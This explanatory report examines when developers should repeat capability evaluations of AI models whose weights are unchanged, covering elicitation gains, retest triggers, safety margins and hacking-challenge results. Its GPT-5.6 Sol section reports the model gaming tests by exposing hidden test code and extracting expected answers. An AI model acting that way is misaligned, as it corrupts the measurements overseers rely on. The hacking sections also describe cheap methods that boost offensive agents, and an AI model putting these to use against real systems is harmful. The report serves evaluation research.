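# When to repeat capability evaluations of an AI model whose weights have not changed

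## Why a capability claim about fixed weights can go out of date

Before they release a large AI model, developers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. Some look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine included capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A model that scores well below a threshold can go on sale without the stronger safeguards. It may then stay on sale for months or years while the company keeps relying on the old result.

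Even if a model's weights don't change, people learn to get more out of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading developers, warns that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools released later. It suggests that developers leave room for such improvement, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

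### Weights and what surrounds them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers called weights, which are set in two stages of training. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The second stage is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. A model is unchanged if its weights are the same, even if other things around it change.

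A model's performance can change even when its weights do not, because it also depends on elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance from the model, for example by writing better prompts or adding tools such as a web browser. One common aid is a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. Light fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, also counts as elicitation. It technically produces new weights, but anyone who has the original weights can do it cheaply, so a complete account of what those weights make possible has to include it.

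Measured capability also depends on inference compute, the computation used when a model runs rather than when it trains. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A larger budget allows a longer attempt or more attempts. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes capability as a curve over that budget. About 8% of the tasks in its suite of small hacking problems were solved only at ten million tokens or more. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound.

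Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, a training run that uses it counts as twice its actual size. Companies use effective compute to express how far one model is ahead of another.

### What the claim says

A complete claim that a model lacks a capability has the form "no actor with budget R, using methods known at time t, gets performance above threshold θ from weights W." The shorter claim "this model cannot do it" leaves out who is trying and what budget and methods they have.

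Whether a capability claim is true often depends on the budget R, which is easy to overlook. A claim that holds for a lone hobbyist may be false for a state. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, point out that scores at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and scores at low budgets about misuse by people with little money. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties the tester's effort to the effort a motivated bad actor would make.

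Write M(t) for the set of methods known at time t, and P(W, m) for the performance that method m gets from weights W. The best achievable performance is then

C(t) = the maximum of P(W, m) over all methods m in M(t) that cost no more than R,

and the claim is true as long as C(t) ≤ θ.

While W is fixed, C(t) can rise but not fall, provided that people do not forget methods and the methods do not become more expensive. A scaffold that reached 40% on some test last year still reaches 40% with the same weights this year, and a better scaffold published since then can raise the maximum. A sharp rise in computing prices could temporarily put an expensive method beyond R. Individual measurements can also drop through chance or a clumsier set-up, without any change in C(t).

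METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model reaches at a fixed expenditure from the least expenditure needed to reach a fixed score. In terms of the second measure, the same claim is that reaching θ costs more than R, which depends on the price of tokens. Suppose a model needs $50,000 worth of tokens to complete an attack and the actor of concern has $10,000. If the price per token falls by 80%, the actor can afford the attack, even though nobody has discovered anything new.

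A claim that a model can do a task is therefore more durable than a claim that it cannot. One genuine success proves that the weights can do the task. The tester may have made a mistake, such as grading the answer wrongly, but a sound result does not expire. A claim that the model cannot do the task covers every affordable method, including those that nobody at the company tried. A test samples only a few of these methods, so the measured score is at or below C(t) from the first day. OpenAI acknowledges in its own policy that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound. Even a flat curve proves less than it seems to because, as McFadyen and colleagues note, an apparent plateau can come from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps.

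More effort narrows the gap but does not close it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which to stop. The paper says that putting in more effort than the likely attacker is probably too cautious and a poor use of effort, but it does not settle how much is right. If that is correct, developers will keep releasing models based on findings that they "cannot" do something, which a later technique may overturn, so developers need a rule for when to revisit those findings.

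### Four triggers for testing again

A trigger is an event or date that requires a developer to test again or review an earlier finding. The four kinds of trigger are a step increase in training compute or a new checkpoint, a new elicitation method, the end of a set period, and a new ability in a comparable model.

The compute trigger detects new weights that are likely to be stronger than the last ones tested. It is easy to administer because a developer knows how much computation a training run uses. But if it covers only pretraining, it can miss capability gains even in new models. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a standard measure of how well the raw model predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Models learn to write code and solve scientific problems during that later stage.

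The compute trigger never fires for finished weights, because the amount of compute used to train them no longer grows. A policy with no other trigger therefore requires no further tests of a finished model, however much elicitation improves.

Each new checkpoint is a new set of weights, so an earlier result may or may not apply to it. In 2026 the UK's AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A finding from the older checkpoint that the model could not complete the attack would have been wrong for the newer one. Findings that a model can do a task may not carry over either, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to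 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Some developers have tested one snapshot and then used automated measures to confirm that later ones stay close to it, but the Frontier Model Forum judged in April 2025 that these techniques were not yet reliable.

The elicitation trigger directly addresses the reason capability claims go out of date. When someone publishes a better scaffold, or finds that a longer token budget improves results, the developer tries it on the old weights. Experiments on existing models have shown that the gains can be large. But the trigger depends on someone noticing the method and judging it new enough to count. Techniques that attackers keep secret will not set it off.

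Re-evaluating on a fixed schedule requires no such judgement, and outsiders can easily check whether the company kept to it. A schedule doesn't detect particular events, but it is useful for catching gradual change. Falling token prices and many small improvements in tooling can together push a model past a capability threshold, even if none of them would justify a new evaluation alone.

The last trigger is a newer model of similar size and general ability doing something that the older model failed to do. The older model may have failed because of poor elicitation, so the method that worked on the newer model is worth trying on the older one. But the newer model may have learned the skill in training while the older one lacks it, so the comparison alone does not show that the older model has the skill.

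Developers also use comparison to clear new models. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer shows that a new model scores below a reference model already judged safe. If the finding about the reference model goes out of date, so does every clearance that relies on it. Retesting one old model can therefore mean that several others need to be reassessed.

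### How long a margin lasts

A model's safety margin is the gap between its measured ability and the threshold. By assuming a rate of improvement, a developer can use this margin to estimate when the model will reach the threshold.

Take an invented example. A model scores 20% on a test of some dangerous skill, and the threshold is 50%. Better elicitation adds 10 points every six months. From the start of a new test, the company needs three months to finish it and put stronger safeguards in place. The margin is 30 points, which at that rate lasts 18 months. Take off the three months, and the next test must start within 15 months. In general,

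latest start = (threshold − score) ÷ rate of gain − time to test and respond.

Now suppose someone publishes a new method the day after the test, and it immediately raises the best achievable score by 25 points, to 45%. The remaining five points of margin will last three months. The company needs all three months for testing, so it has to start immediately.

| Months since the test | Best score with steady gains | Best score with the new method as well |
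|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 30% | 55% |
| 12 | 40% | 65% |
| 15 | 45% | 70% |
| 18 | 50% | 75% |

A company that retested only on schedule would begin the next test in month 15, a year after the model reached the threshold in month 3, and would have its safeguards ready in month 18. With a six-month interval, the test would start in month 6 and the safeguards would be ready in month 9, still six months after the model reached the threshold. If the method appears in month 3 or later, steady gains will already have used up enough of the margin that the model reaches the threshold the same day. No retesting schedule handles that case, so the company would need a larger margin to begin with or safeguards already in place.

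All three inputs are less certain in practice than in the example. A company has the most control over the response time. The Frontier Model Forum put the time needed for the more demanding tests of models near a threshold at a few days to a couple of weeks, with more if the first results warrant it. Most of a three-month allowance would therefore go to building and checking safeguards. The starting score is a lower bound. If the model could have scored 30% rather than 20% on the day of the test, the 15 months shrink to nine.

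The rate of gain is the weakest of the three because it is a forecast. Some policies allow for this uncertainty by setting their alarm below the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, interprets one policy's "safety buffer" as an allowance for later improvements of this kind, and criticises the policy for giving little detail on how the company chose the buffer's size. The review adds that such improvements produce larger gains in reasoning models, which often do better with more inference compute. A rate measured on older models may therefore be too low for current ones.

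### The same name, different weights or different safeguards

All of this assumes that one knows which weights are in question, but a product name does not reliably identify them. Mythos Preview was one name for two checkpoints. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes part of a public dispute over the model's hacking ability to this, because some benchmark results came from the early version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others from the much stronger April version. Two product names can also refer to the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and computer security, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

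A model's safeguards can also change after release while its name stays the same. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has documented this with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by experts with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. On 2 July 2026 they retested four models that they had first tested in May, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. On the harmless prompts, none of the four models' rates changed by more than about two percentage points.

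With Gemini the cause is fairly clear. In May the model itself wrote all of the refusals, but by July almost all came from a filter in the interface through which customers reach the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the same kind of change, in both directions, in later runs. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the dangerous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month. SecureBio attributes both shifts to blocks at the interface. An outsider cannot confirm that the weights stayed the same throughout, but these results can be explained without a change in the weights.

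None of this is evidence about C(t). BioTIER records whether a reply contains the substance of what the user asked for, not whether it is correct. Refusal rates can go up or down with a company's policy, whereas the ceiling on what the weights can do only rises. Confusing the two is risky for anyone who tests for dangerous abilities through the public product, because a stricter filter lowers the score, which looks like a missing ability. For that reason, some developers keep low-refusal versions of their models for testing, and Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 rather than Fable 5.1 to measure underlying capabilities.

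## How much better tools and prompting raised the scores of existing models

To estimate how long a safety margin will last, a developer needs to know how far a tested model's score could rise with better elicitation. Researchers have measured such gains since at least 2023, mostly on software, mathematics and general reasoning rather than on dangerous skills. The gains range from nothing to what many times more training would produce. Changes to the tests have sometimes affected scores as much as new elicitation methods have.

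### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques that researchers had tried on very different tests. Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a general knowledge quiz may not represent the same amount of progress, so they needed a common unit. They chose training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

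compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

A gain of 5 means that, on that test, the technique helped as much as training the model with five times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments. They looked for small models that used a technique and beat larger models that did not. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's scores on these tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

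Where they found no such pair, they assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. For example, training a checking model to mark each step of a maths solution, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points. On the same test, 200 times more training compute had added 20 points. The technique was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200 to the power 8/20, or about 8.

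| Type of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of original compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Showing the model a few solved examples | From about 2 to over 26, depending on the test | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some maths tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 |
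| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and compares several courses of action | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among answers | A second model that rates 100 candidate solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on two science and maths tests, over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | 1 |

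Most of the techniques studied in "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A re-evaluation trigger based on training compute would have missed the invention of step-by-step prompting, even though on some tests it helped as much as a ninefold increase in training compute.

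These figures are rough, and several are probably too high. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. A large gain can also mean that extra training improves scores on that test only slightly. The figure for step-by-step reasoning came from a large Google model trained on too little data for its size, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models. The logarithmic method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test for the combination of cleaned scientific text and a vote among many answers. They considered some of these estimates implausible.

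Compute-equivalent gain could not be calculated for many scaffolds. A bare language model cannot run a chemistry experiment or operate a computer for an hour, so no amount of training compute would allow a fair comparison. Many evaluations of dangerous abilities involve tasks like these, so the measure is least useful for them.

### Retraining and scaffolding compared on GPT-4

METR (2024) measured gains on agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over many steps. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions, and allowed up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR measured the gains from OpenAI's further training separately from the gains it could add around a finished model.

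For the first part, METR kept its scaffold the same and changed the version of GPT-4. The model straight from pretraining completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. That improvement was about as large as the one METR got by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But OpenAI's training had changed the weights, so the 25-point gain does not show how much better tools can improve a model whose weights stay the same.

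For the second part, METR kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning, and reworked the prompts. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%. Each figure had a margin of error of six points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

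METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained it competently for such work. With the same model, two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless set-up can easily lower a score.

The 8 points may understate what was possible, because METR had only limited access to the model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and left several obvious techniques untried. OpenAI had probably also trained GPT-4 more for ordinary office and programming work than for anything dangerous, which may leave more room for improvement on dangerous tasks. But the 8 points may also exaggerate the improvement, because METR had included some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed at them, which tends to inflate differences between agents.

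The result for the raw model matters to developers who test a model partway through training. A company that tested GPT-4 before its further training would have recorded 5% for an agent that could soon reach 38%. In elicitation guidelines published the same day, METR (2024) asks for a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of later improvement, rather than what it can do now.

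### Newer scaffolds on newer models

By 2025 AI companies were selling their own scaffolds for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The online critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world use came from these products rather than from better models, and that METR misses this improvement because it never tests models inside them.

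In February, METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5's performance in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them. METR repeatedly resampled the tasks at random to see how much the results depended on the choice of tasks. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

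METR tested whether the commercial scaffolds needed more tokens by quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. However, METR's versions of the two products were somewhat rough, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might have suited Codex better than GPT-5 did. The products are also designed for a person to check in on the work, which nobody does during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. Claude Code may therefore make programmers more productive without raising the score on a test that the model must complete without human help.

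Agents may also leave part of a larger budget unused. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a case study of agents on optimisation tasks, found that agents with larger budgets used more in total but a smaller share of what was available. The researchers then built scaffolds designed to make agents use more of their budgets. An evaluator who offers 32 million tokens should therefore check how many the model used before concluding that more would not help.

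It is unknown whether gains on fixed weights are growing or shrinking. Both METR experiments found little benefit from scaffolds on software tasks, but they used different models, tasks and measures. Gains could plausibly be shrinking, since developers now train models to plan and use tools, which scaffolds once had to help them do. They could also be growing. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefit more from such techniques, and models have continued to solve more hacking tasks when given larger token budgets. To settle the question, someone would have to test each year's best methods on the same weights and tasks.

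### Revised tests and unchanged models

METR expresses software ability as a time horizon. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted chance is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model itself usually works much faster than a person.

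In January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks. It removed 15, added 73 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AISI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, including these:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
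| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a company had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have passed as safe on the old tasks, at 138 minutes, but crossed the threshold on the new ones, at 214 minutes, even though nobody had found a better way of using it. The old result did not justify much confidence, however, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Most of the new estimates fall within the old intervals, though the one for GPT-4 1106 falls slightly below.

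METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It checked the effect of the software by running five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. The estimated time horizon for o3 fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates in the two systems, and both did better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran in both systems had almost the same time horizons in each.

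A retest with newer software can produce a lower score than the original test even though the model's best achievable performance has not fallen. A company that finds such a drop should not relax safeguards because of it.

An estimate can also change without anyone running the model again. In March, METR (2026) reported that a penalty in its curve-fitting had mistakenly made every curve too shallow. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The same analysis showed how sensitive the method is for strong models. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the horizon to about seven hours, almost entirely because of a handful of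 machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The average time of successful attempts is a poor measure of a task's difficulty if some people fail, and can't be calculated if everyone does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

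All of this matters most for the strongest models, which can do nearly every task in the set. Cotra (2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. From May 2026, METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

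Developers also revise their own comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots scores against reasoning effort instead of giving a single number. It says that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those OpenAI first published. Where they differ, the weights may have changed as well as the test.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs in which it cheated

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, produced three very different time horizons from one set of runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its final answer would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any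 other public model it had tested with ReAct.

METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times as much. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

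None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that steals the answer to a task might have been able to solve it, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Finding a flaw in a test is also a skill, and in an evaluation of hacking ability it may be close to the skill that worries the evaluator.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

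The count of cheating runs can go out of date. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and people then review the flagged runs. A better detector could find cheating in old runs that METR had counted as honest successes, which would lower the score. If reviewers later decided that they had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, the score would rise. A developer can redo this part of an evaluation from saved records, without running the model again.

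### From measured gains to an interval

METR's 2024 study comes closest to giving a rate of gain for fixed weights, because its four scaffolds roughly followed a year of METR's own development work. They added 8 points. At that rate, the 30-point margin of the hypothetical model in the previous section would last almost four years. But treating the two margins of error as independent gives a rough range of zero to about 16 points for the true gain, so the 30-point margin could run out in less than two years or never.

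Even a precise figure would apply only to the tasks on which it was measured. Toolformer's tools raised scores on some tests by more than a twentyfold increase in compute would have, but they did not help with translation. A rate measured on programming may be far too low or far too high for biology.

Gains also arrive unevenly. Davidson and colleagues report that adding six techniques, one after another, to a small version of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that solves programming problems, raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques together added 5.6 points, and the other four roughly cancelled each other out. A developer who measured the change over the first three steps would have found almost no improvement, even though most of it came just afterward.

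Davidson and colleagues left the rate of improvement over time as a question for future research, and said an answer would help developers decide how large a safety buffer to keep. Two researchers who signed as Eli and Joel later tried to forecast the rate, but warned that their forecast was incomplete and contained a lot of guesswork. METR's figure for how fast time horizons double does not measure this rate, because it compares new models with older ones.

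Time horizons are also awkward to use for measuring a safety margin. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In the new estimates, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model whose horizon is a tenth of the threshold may be close to it or far from it, depending on how long the threshold is.

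These studies therefore do not support any particular interval, such as six months or a year. A developer that retests on a schedule has to base the interval on other things, such as how much harm a late discovery would cause and how much time and money a test takes. A full time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The studies better support retesting when a promising new method appears, and re-examining an old result when someone finds a flaw in the test or its scoring.

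When a developer retests a model, it needs to know which change affected the score. METR could tell that its new software mattered less than its new tasks because it had run some models with both the old and new software on the same tasks. A developer can do the same by trying the new method on the old test before changing the test. Retesting also requires continued access to the old model. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original series, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so an outside evaluator may need the developer's help to repeat a test.

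## Repeated hacking tests on unchanged models

Several teams have run the same model, with unchanged weights, on the same hacking tasks using different set-ups, and scores have doubled or tripled. On software tasks, by comparison, METR's better scaffold added only 8 points to GPT-4's score.

Most of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, a common training format in computer security. The organisers build a deliberately flawed program or system and hide a piece of text, called the flag, in it. Anyone who finds the flag has solved the challenge, so a computer can grade the attempts.

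### InterCode-CTF, 2023 to 2024

In *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023), Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. They gave GPT-4 ten turns per challenge, where a turn is one command and its result. It solved 40 challenges, each within four turns. After four turns, it tended to repeat its commands with small changes. They concluded that language agents could not yet carry out multi-step hacking tasks without further work on the set-up.

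In March 2024, a team at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 hacking challenges. In September, another team solved 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent that had special interactive tools. A group at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, then solved 81 of 85 with well-known techniques. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes. The model could see its whole history instead of the last five steps, and it saw more of each command's output. It had up to 30 turns and more software tools. It also wrote down its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through, and had five attempts at each challenge.

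The published scores are not directly comparable, because the teams used different models and left out different tasks. Palisade dropped 15, mostly because they relied on internet resources that no longer existed. If all 15 counted as failures, its score would be 81 of 100. Palisade also ran several models in something close to the original set-up, which gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Set-up | Attempts per task | Solved (of 85) |
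|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 10 | 53 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | Improved | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview making the plan | Improved | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o went from solving 26 tasks to solving 79 with the same weights. Allowing ten attempts in the original set-up added 17 tasks, and the other 36 required the improved set-up. Using a newer model, o1-preview, for the planning added only two tasks.

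However, that split depends on the order of the changes. In the original set-up, o1-preview solved 23 more tasks than GPT-4o, so a newer model helped a great deal while the method was poor. Once the method was good, only six tasks remained unsolved, so a better planner could solve at most six more.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, also found that method mattered more than using a newer model. Their agent, which had better tools and could look up notes drawn from write-ups of past contests, raised the number of challenges GPT-4 Turbo solved from 39 of 100 to 73. With the tools alone it solved 59, and with the notes alone 61. They then gave the 27 unsolved challenges to o1-preview, which solved 11. Some of those 11 may have been due to a second attempt or the different prompt that o1-preview needed, rather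 than to the newer model itself.

The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Palisade's agent once submitted the flag for a different challenge, and when Turtayev and colleagues told it to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right. They thought seven of the nine were probably easy to guess. Removing all nine would still leave GPT-4o with 70 solved tasks, far above 26. However, this check may not have caught every memorised answer.

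Palisade published its results in December 2024, less than four months after the date of the GPT-4o snapshot it used. A developer that had tested the snapshot in August and scheduled its next test for six months later would still have been relying on the low score. But the claim that GPT-4o could not solve most of these challenges was false from the start, and better elicitation in the first test would have shown this, since the main prompting technique, ReAct, had been public since 2022.

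The poor starting point also helps explain why these gains are much larger than METR's. METR's simplest scaffold was already competent, whereas the original InterCode-CTF set-up cut off output the model needed to read and ended each attempt after ten turns.

The test soon became too easy. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a score of 74 out of 76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the company's version. Retesting such a model on the same challenges could hardly detect an improvement, so a developer would need harder ones.

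### What an adversary can add for under $36

The Palisade team designed its improvements by hand. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an adversary could get with no outside expertise and no stronger model, only a small amount of computing. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, and allowed eight hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36 to rent. The adversary could spend that time in five ways:

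| Freedom | What the adversary does | Changes the weights? | Needs to restart the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Tries the same task again from the beginning | No | Yes |
| More rounds | Lets each attempt run longer | No | No |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite its instructions after each failure | No | Yes |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs | Yes | No |
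| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its own scaffold on practice tasks | No | No |

Four of the five methods leave the weights unchanged, and customers of a closed model could use them through the ordinary interface unless the developer's safeguards stopped them. The fifth, self-training, requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

The baseline agent solved 58% of 36 held-out InterCode-CTF tasks in a single attempt. Within the budget, the best approach raised that rate by more than 40%, to above 81%. Prompt refinement worked best, ahead of plain repetition, because the model could learn from each failure. Self-training on only 33 successful runs also helped. Training for twice as long made the model's attempts more alike, so repeated tries became less useful.

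Part of the gain comes from counting many attempts instead of one. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, then

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to pick k runs from the n − c failures) ÷ (number of ways to pick k runs from all n).

Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 12 runs. Its pass@1 is 25%, but its pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. An evaluator who already allows ten attempts has captured much of the benefit of repeated attempts, and would find a smaller gain than Wei and colleagues did.

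Whether an attacker can use those extra attempts depends on the target. Someone with a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A live system may lock accounts or block an address after a few failures, which rules out repeated sampling and prompt refinement. The attacker then has to prepare in advance through self-training or workflow refinement, both of which quickly use up the eight-hour budget. Self-training and its evaluation took about seven hours. Letting the agent run longer on a single attempt stopped helping after 40 rounds. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing risk separately for the two kinds of target.

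They also compared seven earlier evaluations, including some of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Five used repeated attempts and two varied the number of rounds, but none tried prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. They say evaluators should at least keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

The experiment used one fairly small model and 36 school-level tasks, so the 40% figure is not a reliable estimate for other models. The experiment does show that an improvement large enough to matter can cost less than $36, which makes it hard to argue that only well-funded attackers could achieve one.

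### Success rates and token budgets

The UK's AISI has studied the simplest of these freedoms, a longer attempt, on much stronger models. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular each ran private hacking tasks with unusually large limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that summarised earlier work so the model could continue after its memory filled up. They found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and that older models also improved, but by less.

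In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a model scores s at budget B₀, and each doubling adds d points, then its score at budget B is roughly

s + d × log₂(B ÷ B₀).

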